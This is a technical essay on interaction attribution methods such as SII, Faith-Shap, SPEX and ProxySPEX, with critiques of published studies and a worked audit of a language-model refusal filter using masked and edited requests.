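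The problem doesn't show up in R² because R² measures error relative to how much the outputs vary. Under the all-ones baseline, an R² of 0.991 leaves an error of about 9.5% of the outputs' spread of 6.45, or 0.61. Under the average baseline, an R² of 0.953 leaves about 22% of a spread of 0.20, or 0.04. These rough figures, calculated from averages, suggest that the fit with the higher R² had about 14 times the absolute error. Pair scores are especially sensitive to such errors because each discrete derivative combines four outputs. If the proxy is off by at most ε on every masked input, *TN-SHAP-G* bounds the error at 2ε for a single score and 4ε for a pair's SII.

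*TN-SHAP-G* recommends R² as a practical guide to the accuracy of the scores, and both R² and accuracy rose as the proxies trained. However, the comparison across baselines shows that R² can be a poor guide when the outputs have a different spread.

The results also depend on which masked inputs are sampled. For triples of atoms joined in a triangle, similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.91 when the sample included more inputs that differed only in those three atoms. The sample also grew from about 156 inputs to 282, but uniform sampling with the same budget reached only 0.75. An auditor who suspects a particular group of phrases should therefore sample requests that include or omit those phrases, instead of relying on random masks.

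### From planted functions to a large model

If a method can't find a planted interaction as simple as the product of two independent features, there is little reason to trust it on a language model. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, partly because a trained network may not have learned every interaction that researchers planted.

In the IH benchmark, if the weights of the 20 products are drawn uniformly before scaling, about five of them will typically each account for less than 1% of the label's variance. A network that explains 99% of the variance could miss one of these products entirely. A score of zero for that pair would describe the network correctly, but the benchmark would count it as a failure. The reverse case is more worrying for an auditor. The network may have learned an interaction that nobody planted, and a test based on the label would count detecting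 it as a mistake.

A large model also differs from these planted functions in ways that affect the scores. The IH tests used independent features, and each effect involved at most two of them. The words in a large model's input depend on each other, and a refusal may depend on many of them.

Estimation can also get harder. *TN-SHAP-G* relies on interactions following the molecule's bonds, but a graph transformer lets distant atoms affect each other directly. On a graph transformer, the method's fit to masked outputs was only 0.52 even after tuning. The similarity of the single scores was 0.92 on the six molecules tested.

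Outside data sometimes provide another check. Janizek and colleagues trained a model on 12,362 measurements of how leukemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. IH found a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, and separate data confirmed that the drugs' effects combine in this way. This result supports the model and the score together for one pair of drugs, but it doesn't show how often separate data would confirm the scores for other pairs.

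An auditor of a language-model filter can avoid estimation error by treating whole phrases as features. A request divided into 12 phrases has only 4,096 masked versions, so the auditor can run them all and compute every index exactly. To test whether the scores recover a known interaction, the auditor can retrain a copy of the filter to refuse whenever two otherwise harmless phrases appear together, confirm that it does so, and check whether the scores identify the pair. This added rule may be simpler than those the filter learned in ordinary training. The test is harder if a third phrase cancels the refusal, because the interaction then depends on context and different indices can give different results.

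## Studies of language models

Early examples of interaction scores for language models came from film reviews. Janizek and colleagues applied Integrated Hessians to DistilBERT, which correctly classified "this movie was not bad", and found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". In an example from Tsai and colleagues, Faith-Shap assigns a high score to the pair "Never forgot".

These examples are easy to follow but weak as evidence. The researchers selected them, and a reader can judge only whether each pair of words makes sense in English. Fifty reviews of 15 words contain 5,250 pairs, so a few would make sense even if most of the scores were wrong. Each example supports a claim about how the method divides the model's output for one sentence, relative to one baseline.

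### How SPEX searches long prompts

A 1,000-word prompt has 499,500 word pairs and about 166 million triples, too many to score one by one. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) avoid listing them all by assuming that only a few sets of features matter much.

SPEX writes the value function as a Fourier transform. Its building block for a set S equals +1 when the masked input keeps an even number of the features in S, and −1 when it keeps an odd number. Each block has a weight F(S), called a Fourier coefficient:

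v(T) = sum over all S of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) · F(S).

For the AND filter, the coefficients are 1/4 for the empty set, −1/4 for each phrase and 1/4 for the pair. SPEX finds the large coefficients in four steps.

1. It picks eight random sets of features and runs the model on the 256 masked inputs that combinations of those sets produce. A feature stays in the input if an odd number of the chosen sets contain it. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, each of which adds up the coefficients of many feature sets. If few coefficients are large, most of the large ones end up in a total with no other large one.
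2. It repeats the runs with certain features flipped from kept to masked or back. A coefficient changes sign when the flip affects an odd number of its features. The coefficient of "strangle" and "a person" changes sign if SPEX flips either phrase, but not if it flips both. The flips follow an error-correcting code from digital communications, so the pattern of sign changes identifies a set of up to about five features despite some noise.
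3. It subtracts each identified coefficient from the totals that contain it, which may leave another large coefficient on its own. SPEX runs three such designs together and repeats this step until it finds nothing new.
4. It converts the coefficients into the standard scores.

| Score of a set S | Formula |
|---|---|
| BII | (−2)^\|S\| · F(S) |
| Möbius coefficient | (−2)^\|S\| · sum of F(T) over all T containing S |
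| Faith-Banzhaf at order ℓ | the same, but only for T with at most ℓ features |
| SII | (−2)^\|S\| · sum of F(T) / (\|T\| − \|S\| + 1) over T containing S, where \|T\| − \|S\| is even |

In the AND filter, the pair's BII is 4 · 1/4 = 1, as before. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores follow from the Möbius coefficients.

Kang and colleagues chose the Fourier form because small errors in the outputs stay small in the coefficients. However, converting from this form can enlarge the errors. For a group of four phrases, the conversion multiplies any error in the Fourier coefficients by 16.

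### How well a short list fits

With the settings used in the main experiments, SPEX needs 16,128 model runs for 8 to 11 features, 21,504 for 12 to 36, and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000. For up to 14 features, running the model on every masked version of the input takes at most 16,384 runs and gives exact scores, so SPEX is useful only for longer inputs.

Kang and colleagues tested the fit on 10,000 new random masks per input. They used DistilBERT for film reviews and Llama 3.2 3B for two question-answering datasets: DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The table shows R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for always predicting the average.

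| Task | Features | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Faith-Banzhaf, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
| DROP | 32–63 words | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too costly |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
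| HotpotQA | 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |

Including interactions improves predictions of a model's output when parts of its input are masked, although pairwise scores provide much of the improvement where software can compute them. For the longest reviews, SPEX used about 82 coefficients on average, far fewer than the number of words.

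The test covers only part of what an auditor needs, because random masks rarely leave a prompt nearly complete. It also favors methods that weight all masked inputs equally. Shapley values, which have a different purpose, scored as low as −17.3.

The assumption that only a few coefficients are large can fail for the rules that matter in a safety filter. For example, the filter that blocks a document only when all ten steps of a procedure appear has 1,024 Fourier coefficients, each of size 1/1,024, so none stands out. A random mask keeps all ten steps with a probability of only 1/1,024. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail without sparsity.

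People have marked the sentences needed for each answer in HotpotQA, so interaction attributions can be checked against human labels. The top ten sets from SPEX matched the marked sentences better than the top ten from third-order Faith-Shap or Faith-Banzhaf. In one input of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three marked sentences. However, the measure gives full credit to a set containing a single marked sentence, so a high score does not show that the sentences interact.

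SPEX's design supports accounting claims, and also approximate counterfactual claims about random masking where the fit is good.

### Decision trees as a stand-in

Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute on a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs fewer runs because it uses a second regularity. When a set of features has a large Fourier coefficient, its smaller subsets usually do too. On 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, removing one feature from a set with one of the largest coefficients gave another such set more than 80% of the time.

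ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. These are small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. An algorithm then computes the trees' exact Fourier coefficients from the leaves upward. At a split on a feature, it averages the coefficients of the two branches to get those of the sets without that feature. For the sets with the feature, it subtracts the kept branch's coefficients from the masked branch's and halves the result.

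A tree for the AND filter first splits on "strangle" and outputs 0 if that word is masked. Otherwise it splits on "a person" and outputs 0 if that phrase is masked and 1 if it is not. The second split has coefficients 1/2 for the empty set and −1/2 for "a person". Combining it with the zero branch gives the coefficients listed earlier, 1/4, −1/4, −1/4 and 1/4. ProxySPEX then keeps the largest coefficients and can refit them to the original outputs. About 200 coefficients were enough in two of the tasks.

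Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features. The run limits they tested for ProxySPEX work out to between 1,300 and 5,300 for the same number of features. They report that ProxySPEX fits as well as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and 15–25% better than LASSO, a regression that here scores only single features. They tested film reviews of 256 to 512 words on DistilBERT, image captions on CLIP, and the two question-answering tasks on Llama models. The main text and the appendix name different versions of Llama.

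The trees did badly on an artificial function built from ten unrelated five-way parity terms, in which no set of fewer than five features had any effect. As with ProxySHAP, an interaction may be missing only because the trees did not capture it.

Butler and colleagues present ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, before other methods study how the model computes with them. They also applied it inside Llama 3.1 8B, treating 96 attention heads (components that move information between words) in three layers as features and masking a head by setting its output to zero. With accuracy on 120 US history questions as the value function, they evaluated 5,000 random subsets in about two and a half hours. Keeping the heads selected with ProxySPEX gave better accuracy on new questions than keeping those selected with LASSO or the best random subset. Masking heads supports counterfactual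 claims about removing them, which are closer to claims about mechanism than those from masking words, but it does not show what the heads compute.

### A trolley heading the wrong way

Kang and colleagues also studied a reasoning failure. In their version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, and pulling the lever might strain an unstretched muscle. The model must say whether it is true or false that you should not pull the lever. The right answer is "true", but GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered "false" 92.1% of the time.

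Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative four-way interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the original puzzle.

*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up test with real words. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, but replacing all four words with synonyms brought the failure rate close to zero. This is much better evidence than a plausible list of words because it tests prompts that SPEX had not used, and it directly supports a counterfactual claim about those replacements.

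The post's results do not establish a four-way interaction, because changing only "pulling" and "lever" might have fixed the answer. A full test needs 16 prompts to cover every combination of original and replaced words, but the post gives results for only two kinds of replacement. The synonym test is consistent with overfitting as the mechanism but does not rule out other explanations.

The result was less clear for Llama 3.2 3B, which solved the same puzzle 11.8% of the time. SPEX identified words in the final sentence about stretching and a three-way interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet". Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%, but the model still failed about four times in five. Deleting the whole sentence also does not test the three-word interaction.

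### AND-OR interactions in legal judgments

*Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024) examines whether a model can reach a correct judgment for bad reasons. Its explanations can include both AND effects, which count when every phrase in a set is present, and OR effects, which count when at least one is.

The researchers split the value function into two parts:

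v_and = v/2 + γ and v_or = v/2 − γ,

where γ can differ for every masked input. They compute Möbius coefficients from the first part and the corresponding OR effects from the second. They then choose γ to make the sum of the absolute effects as small as possible. For the OR filter, AND effects alone give 1, 1 and −1, a total of 3. A single OR effect of 1 describes the same filter, so the method prefers it.

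The study covered two general models, Qwen2.5-14B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and two legal models, SaulLM-7B and BAI-Law-13B. The researchers used 100 cases for each legal task. Two senior lawyers chose ten informative phrases per case, which gives 1,024 masked versions of each case. Sixteen experts and volunteers sorted the phrases into three classes.

In one case, Andy chases and bites Charlie, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. The model has to judge Andy, and the correct answer is assault.

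| Label | Meaning | Phrases in Andy's case |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | bears directly on the judgment | "chased", "with an axe", "bit", "slightly injured" |
| Irrelevant | not a direct reason for the judgment | "morning", "had an argument" |
| Forbidden | misleading, such as another person's acts | "hit", "with a shovel", "injuring", "death" |

An AND effect is reliable if its set contains at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden one. An OR effect is reliable in proportion to the share of its phrases that are relevant. The overall score is

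reliable share = sum of the absolute reliable effects / sum of all absolute effects,

with effects near zero left out. The researchers report that more than half of the effects were unreliable, even when the judgments were correct. In Andy's case, the reliable share was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law. For SaulLM, "with a shovel" had an effect of +0.93 on the assault score and "death" had −1.04, larger than the +0.33 for "bit".

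The reliable shares are hard to interpret without a comparison. Four of the ten phrases in Andy's case are relevant, so if every effect belonged to one phrase chosen at random, the expected reliable share would be 40%. OR effects on random sets would also average 40%, while AND effects on random pairs would average 31%. SaulLM's 41.5% could mean that the model uses the facts almost indiscriminately, or that the rule is too strict.

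A simple hypothetical example suggests that the rule can be too strict. A sensible reader judges whether Andy committed assault from some or all of three phrases, which describe Andy's bite, Bob's blow and Charlie's death. With the bite alone, the reader calls Andy's act assault, a score of 1. Adding the death without Bob's blow makes the reader suspect Andy of homicide, and the assault score drops to 0. Adding the blow as well returns the score to 1. Without the bite, the score is always 0.

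The AND effects are +1 for the bite, −1 for the bite with the death, and +1 for all three. Adding OR effects cannot make the total smaller. Two of the three effects contain forbidden phrases, so this reader's reliable share is one third, which is lower than SaulLM's. The reader needs to see Bob's acts to work out that they are Bob's.

The researchers also found that positive and negative effects cancelled by more than about 60%, which they attribute to ambiguity in the models' judgments. The sensible reader's effects cancel by 67% under their formula.

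A better test in the study needs no interaction scores. In a case where two men rob Andy, SaulLM's judgment was "Robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. This supports the counterfactual claim that the victim's occupation affected the judgment, which is a fault under any reasonable labelling of phrases.

### From interacting phrases to inference patterns

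The paper's title overstates both results. The paper calls the effects inference patterns because they reproduce the model's output on every masked input. But such effects can reproduce any value function, even a table of random numbers, so the exact match is no evidence about how the model reached its judgment.

Sparsity is better evidence, because most of the effects were near zero, which would not happen with random numbers. It shows that the value function has a short description under the chosen baseline. The description is short partly because the researchers trained the baseline and chose γ to shorten it. Models that work differently can also have the same value function, and therefore the same list of patterns.

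Because low-order effects are strong, the researchers conclude that the models guess from local phrases, and they question whether language models can reason in long chains. This does not follow either, because the order of an effect is the number of phrases that must be present together, and a model can take many internal steps to process a single phrase.

The design thus supports accounting claims about ten phrases. A researcher could go further by using the scores to predict the model's judgment in an unmasked case. If SaulLM counts Bob's shovel against Andy, then giving Bob a different weapon should change Andy's assault score. A mechanism claim would also require changing the internal activations that connect the weapon to the person and observing the effect on the judgment.

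### The same question in a different format

An interaction that is a lasting part of how a model reasons should survive a trivial change to the prompt, such as from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* tests this on 50 open models. The researchers took multiple-choice questions, treated the words of the question and options as features, and computed all AND and OR effects under five templates that differed only in details such as letter case and separators.

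For a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the effect of "lay" and "eggs" barely changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, while the effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. When the template changed a model's answer, about half of the strong effects reversed sign, and only 2.7–6.8% kept both their sign and approximate size. Most strong effects were unstable even when the answer stayed the same.

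The study's sensitivity score divides the change in each effect by the effect's mean absolute size, then averages the results, so the maximum is 2. It ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. For an effect that keeps its sign, a score of 1.27 means a change by a factor of about 4.5. Scores were lower for larger models, instruction-tuned models and prompts with worked examples, mainly because low-order effects were more stable. Models that activate only some of their parameters for each input were more sensitive than comparable models that use all of them.

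The researchers attribute the instability of large groups to unstable internal representations of complex patterns, but part of it may come from how the coefficients are calculated. A Möbius coefficient for k features combines 2^k outputs. If a new template shifts each output independently by a typical amount σ, the coefficient shifts by about σ · 2^(k/2), which is 2σ for a pair and 16σ for a group of eight. Small, independent changes in the outputs would therefore make large groups look the least stable.

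The design supports accounting claims for each template and a direct comparison between templates. An auditor should recompute an important score under several harmless format changes. If the score reverses sign, the auditor should not report it as a property of the question.

### Components of an agent

Masking words produces prompts that no one would write. *More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) avoids this by treating five parts of an AI agent as the features: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each part is a block of instructions in the prompt, and leaving one out gives an agent that a developer could deploy. Liu ran all 32 combinations on Llama 3.1 8B.

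On HotpotQA, an agent with only tool use averaged 0.233 over ten repetitions, compared with 0.177 for an agent with all five components. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the best agent combined tool use, structured reasoning and reflection. It got 43% right, compared with 24% for the agent with all five. These counterfactual claims about adding and removing components are well supported, at least for the 8B model. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the eight combinations that Liu tried on HotpotQA hardly differed.

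Liu also fitted regressions to the 32 HotpotQA scores. A model with only single-component effects explained 91.6% of the variance. Adding all pairwise interactions raised this to 93.7% but lowered R² on left-out combinations from 0.87 to 0.75. Liu concludes that the components act mostly additively.

That conclusion depends heavily on one component. In a calculation from the published scores, the presence or absence of tool use alone explains 86% of the variance. Part of its effect is an artifact, because the tool instructions contain the command for submitting an answer. The high R² is therefore weak evidence that the other four components combine additively.

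Structured reasoning and reflection show what an additive summary can hide. With memory and planning left out, the discrete derivative of the two is

- without tools: 0.054 − 0.099 − 0.050 + 0.047 = −0.048
- with tools: 0.271 − 0.217 − 0.212 + 0.284 = +0.126.

The difference, 0.174, is the Möbius coefficient of the three components. Liu reports it as 0.175, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.352. Those figures come from a single repetition, and Liu calls the result exploratory. Averaged over ten repetitions, the discrete derivative with tools present is only +0.045. Running every combination removes the error from sampling combinations, but not the noise in each measured score.

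Liu also warns against adding components one at a time, claiming that on GSM8K this procedure would stop at tool use alone. The published scores contradict this claim, because adding reflection raises accuracy from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raises it to 43%, the best result.

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) apply a similar idea to a robot controlled by a vision-language model. Each feature is one kind of input during one phase of a task, such as the camera image while the robot reaches for an object. They replace that input, rerun the whole task in simulation and record whether the robot succeeds. This supports counterfactual claims about success that account for effects that build up as the robot moves.

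Across 30 tasks, Kim and Park found that in pairs of inputs with negative interactions, replacing the earlier input made the later one about 3.3 times as valuable. The increase follows from the definition of a negative interaction, so only its size is a finding. They average discrete derivatives over contexts, with every context size equally represented, and state that this does not approximate SII. But if all contexts of the same size are equally likely, the average equals SII exactly.

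### When the output is random

None of these studies scored interactions in a refusal or a moderation decision. Refusals are harder to score because an auditor may see only the model's sampled text, and the same prompt can get a refusal once and an answer the next time. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine which Shapley axioms still hold for single-feature scores when outputs vary in this way.

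Efficiency can fail if the software draws a new output each time it needs one. In the two-phrase request, the output for "strangle" alone enters the score of "strangle" with weight +1/2 and the score of "a person" with weight −1/2, so the two terms should cancel. If the model refuses on the first draw and answers on the second, an extra 1/2 remains, and the scores no longer sum to the change in output.

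Naudot and colleagues count the symmetry and dummy axioms as satisfied, but only conditionally. A phrase scores zero if the recorded outputs with and without it are always equal. A phrase that doesn't affect the probability of refusal will often fail this condition by chance and get a nonzero score.

Their remedy is to draw one output for each masked input, store it and reuse it. The stored outputs form an ordinary value function, so all three axioms hold for them, but they may not represent the model well. For example, if a model ignores both phrases and refuses half the time, the four stored outputs will be 0, 0, 0 and 1 one time in 16, the same as those of the AND filter. The auditor would then report an interaction of +1 that the model does not have, even though the attribution satisfies all three axioms.

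If the model's provider reveals the probabilities of the output words, an auditor can use those instead of sampled text, as Kang and colleagues did with GPT-4o mini. Otherwise the auditor has to average repeated draws. For a model that refuses half the time, the discrete derivative for a pair of phrases, computed from one draw per masked input, has a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the interaction in the AND filter. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 100 draws for each of the four masked inputs. With three phrases, there are eight masked inputs, and each needs 200 draws.

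## Using interaction scores in an audit

Suppose a filter refuses an 11-phrase request that includes "strangle" and "a person". An auditor runs all 2,048 masked versions, finds that this pair has the highest Faith-Shap score, 0.95, and drafts the finding "The filter refused because the two phrases occurred together." Most readers will take this to mean that the filter would have allowed the user's request if either phrase had been missing, but the score alone can't support that claim.

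### One context out of 512

The draft is about how the two phrases interact when the other nine are all present. This is one of the 512 contexts used to compute a pair score, and every index gives it little weight.

For example, suppose the filter has two rules. It refuses any request that contains both "strangle" and "a person", and any request that contains all nine of the other phrases, which together describe how to make a poison. The pair has a discrete derivative of 1 in every context except the complete request, where it is 0 because the second rule already triggers a refusal.

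| Index | Weight on the context with all nine others | Pair score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| SII | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.045 | 0.955 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| BII | 0.002 | 0.998 |

All four scores are close to 1, yet the filter would have refused this request without either phrase. Conversely, if two phrases interact with strength 1 only in the complete request, their pair score equals the weight in the table, and an auditor who looks only at the top scores will probably miss them.

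### The four-run check

To check the interaction directly, the auditor runs the request intact, without phrase A, without phrase B and without both. The discrete derivative of the four outputs is the interaction in this request. The auditor should also report the outputs, because different sets of outputs can have the same derivative. In the table, 1 means the filter refuses.

| Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both | Discrete derivative | What the filter does |
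|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Refuses only if both phrases are present |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Allows the request only if A is present without B |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Refuses if either phrase is present |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuses whenever B is present |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Refuses with or without the phrases |

Only the first row supports the draft finding. The second row could arise if A is "in my novel" and B is "using methods that really work". The filter would allow the request with A alone, but refuses it when B is added. The derivative is +1, as in the first row, although the filter would also refuse the request if both phrases were removed. The filter with the poison rule produces the last row.

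A model may behave differently on masked inputs than on real ones, so the auditor should write versions that a user could plausibly send. "Strangle a person" could become "strangle the weeds", "photograph a person" and "photograph the weeds", with the rest of the request unchanged. One set of replacements may give an unusual result, so the auditor should try several. Four replacements for each phrase make 25 requests, counting the original, and 16 discrete derivatives. If the interaction disappears only when "poison" replaces "strangle", the filter is probably reacting to violence in general, and the auditor should report that broader category.

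The auditor can use paraphrases to test whether the finding is about meaning or wording. If it is about meaning, the filter should still refuse when "choke someone" replaces "strangle a person". If the filter doesn't refuse, the auditor can report only that it reacts to the original words.

### When a search still needs an index

Four runs are enough to test a pair of features the auditor has already chosen, if the claim is about a single request. If the model's answers vary randomly, the auditor needs to run each version of the request several times.

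With 11 phrases, an auditor can check every pair without computing an interaction index. Running the intact request and the 66 versions with one or two phrases removed gives every pair's discrete derivative in the complete request. This takes 67 runs, compared with 2,048 for exact index scores. With 1,000 words, the same search takes 500,501 runs, while SPEX used about 43,000 on prompts of that length. An auditor could use SPEX to find candidate pairs and then check each one with four runs.

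Removing two phrases can also be too little. Suppose a filter refuses if any of four phrases appears, and a request contains all four. Removing any two leaves the other two, so all four runs in the check end in refusal and the derivative is 0. The indices also include contexts where the other two phrases are missing, so they give each pair a nonzero score: −1/2 (Shapley-Taylor), −1/3 (SII), −0.3 (Faith-Shap) or −1/4 (BII). The auditor can use these scores to identify the four phrases, then confirm the result with a run that leaves out all of them.

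Bilodeau and colleagues, who proved that attribution scores can be no better than guessing about behavior near an input, recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model repeatedly. They work this out for the question of whether a model reacts to a feature at all. Let δ be the range over which the feature may vary, ε the smallest change in output that counts, and L a limit on how steeply the output can change. Their test tries n random values in that range. It never reports a reaction that isn't there, and it detects a real one with probability

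1 − (1 − 2ε/(L·δ))^n.

With L = 1, a 5% range and a 1% change in output, five runs give a 92% probability of detection for one feature. For ten features varied together, the estimate is roughly 20,000 runs for a probability just over 90%. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so brute force works best after something else has narrowed down which features to test.

The guarantee also depends on L, which an auditor of a neural network rarely knows. Phrases have no slope, so they need a different calculation. If 5% of a list of possible replacements for "a person" would change the decision, 45 replacements drawn at random have about a 90% chance of including at least one that changes it.

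### What the report should disclose

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attribution scores, covering the question, the method and the evidence. They wrote it for single-feature scores, so a report on interactions must also state the interaction index and the order of explanation. The table adapts the checklist to the strangling request and adds the direct check.

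| Item | Entry for this finding |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Version of the filter; its refusal score, from 0 to 1, on one request |
| Features | The 11 phrases, with their boundaries marked; all scores shown with their signs |
| Masking and baseline | One fixed replacement for each phrase, listed in full |
| Index and order | Faith-Shap; single phrases and pairs |
| Estimation error | No sampling error, since the auditor ran all 2,048 versions; otherwise the number of runs, random seeds and error range |
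| Fit to masked outputs | Typical and largest error, given separately for versions with one or two phrases masked |
| Sanity and stability | Whether scores change when the model's weights are randomized; whether they survive changes of format |
| Known weaknesses | Masked versions that read unnaturally; phrases that usually occur together |
| Direct check | The four outputs, and the results for every replacement and paraphrase |

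Some of these entries, such as the output, can change the result. Suppose a model refuses 0.25% of the time with neither phrase, 11.9% with either one alone and 88.1% with both. The discrete derivative is 0.64 in probabilities. In log-odds, a scale on which many models add up evidence, the same four outputs are −6, −2, −2 and +2, and the derivative is 0. Both figures are correct, but a reader who doesn't know the scale can't tell whether the phrases interact.

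How the auditor groups words into features matters just as much. If a filter refuses only when "set fire to" and "a person" occur together, the pair scores 1. If the auditor splits the first phrase into "set" and "fire to", the refusal depends on three features, and the SII or Faith-Shap score for "fire to" and "a person" falls to 1/2. If the auditor treats the whole expression as one feature, there is no pair to score.

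The fit also has to be judged against the scale of the model's output. In an example of a completed checklist, Sarpong and Commey report an infidelity of 0.012 for a credit model that predicts the probability of default. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change, so 0.012 means a typical error of about 0.11. An error of that size could matter a great deal to an applicant near the cut-off.

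If the four-run check gives the pattern in the first row, the auditor could write: "With the other nine phrases unchanged, the filter refused the original request and allowed it when we replaced either phrase or both." The auditor can then report the Faith-Shap score as an accounting claim, along with its baseline and order.

### Whether better scores help people decide

A technically sound score may still be of little use to the person reading it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this in their comparison of eight Shapley value versions. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed cases from five datasets on maternal health, consumer credit, home-equity loans, income and card fraud. For each case they saw the model's risk score and, except in control cases, a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with short written reasons. They then chose "risk" or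 "no risk", rated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear.

Depending on the version, the odds of a correct decision were 0.76 to 1.19 times the odds with no explanation, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise. For the zero baseline, the data are compatible with odds anywhere from about 30% lower to 50% higher, so the study can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

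Better benchmark scores did not lead to better decisions. Participants found two top-scoring methods less clear than average. The zero baseline did best on the deletion test, but its odds of a "clear" rating were 0.57 times the average. A version that draws replacement values only from cases with chosen model outputs did best on the reverse test, which adds features back, but its odds were 0.68 times the average. None of the benchmark measures predicted higher clarity or confidence in individual cases, and participants were less confident when explanations concentrated on fewer features.

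Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily. Higher confidence without better accuracy is worrying, but they do not report whether explanations made people follow the model more often when it was wrong.

The participants saw only single-feature scores, so the study doesn't show whether pair scores would help. Pair scores are harder to read, because eleven features have 55 pairs and a negative score can have more than one meaning. A useful experiment would give some auditors the pair scores and others the four outputs, then ask both groups to predict the filter's decisions on edited requests.

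### Finance and other high-stakes uses

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) argue for using Shapley values to explain language models in finance. They cite a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, as calling for interpretable models and clear explanations. They mainly argue that the scores agree with what financial experts already know. They prove, for a fixed baseline, that a word's score is never negative if the word doesn't lower the output in any context. They also prove, again for a fixed baseline, that if one word always raises the output at least as much as another word would in the same position, its score is at least as high. In their examples with FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text, "strong" scores 0.95 in a sentence about earnings and "stable" scores 0.57.

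This is an advantage over a method that could give "strong" a negative score. However, the proofs derive properties of the scores from the model's behavior, so a positive score doesn't show that a word raises the output in every context. The size of a score can also hide large differences between contexts.

In another of their examples that shows this, they asked a general-purpose language model to classify a company by sector from a one-sentence description and published all four outputs for the words "AI" and "lending".

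| Description | Technology | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| "a leading marketplace" | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| "a leading AI marketplace" | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| "a leading lending marketplace" | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| "a leading AI lending marketplace" | 0.56 | 0.33 |

For the finance sector, "AI" has a Shapley value of −0.31, the average of a drop of 0.13 without "lending" and a drop of 0.49 with it. The drop of 0.49 is the one needed to explain why the model gave a lender just a 33% chance of being in finance. The discrete derivative is −0.36 for finance and only −0.07 for technology. This check takes four runs and needs no artificial masks, because all four descriptions are ordinary English.

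Chen and Guo also use the scores to look for faults. The same model gave a hedge fund a 64% chance of being a technology company and a 14% chance of being in finance. According to the scores, "artificial intelligence and machine learning" contributed most to this result, while "trading strategies" contributed very little. They suggest training the model further on financial text. This is a sensible use of the scores, because anyone can test the diagnosis by rewording the fund's description.

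The stakes are higher in credit decisions because a lender may have to give a rejected applicant its reasons. Caraker and colleagues give the example of a notice that a US lender sends under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Retraining the model changes whether income or debt-to-income ratio comes out as the main reason, so the notice would depend on the random seed used in training. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%. They also interpret the EU AI Act's requirement to disclose "known and foreseeable circumstances" that create risks as covering this instability, though this is not a regulator's ruling.

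An interaction can matter to a rejected applicant even if the model never changes. If the model rejected them only because low income coincided with high debt, improving either one would be enough. If it rejects people for either reason alone, the applicant must improve both. The two models can give income and debt the same Shapley values, so a notice based on those values could mislead the applicant about what to change. Running the model on all four combinations of current and realistically improved values would show which case applies.

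In a similar example from medicine, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials. The study treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the survival results, but effects that cancel across contexts can also produce values near zero. Before dropping any rules, researchers with the patient data can recalculate the results without one rule, then without pairs of rules.

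### Evidence from inside the model

If the filter passes the four-run check with many replacements and paraphrases, that is good evidence for a counterfactual claim, but it doesn't show that the filter has a component that recognizes violence against people. To test that mechanism claim, researchers need access to the model's internal activations.

1. Find a signal that appears on the original request and on none of the three edited ones. A signal that appears whenever "strangle" does is not enough.
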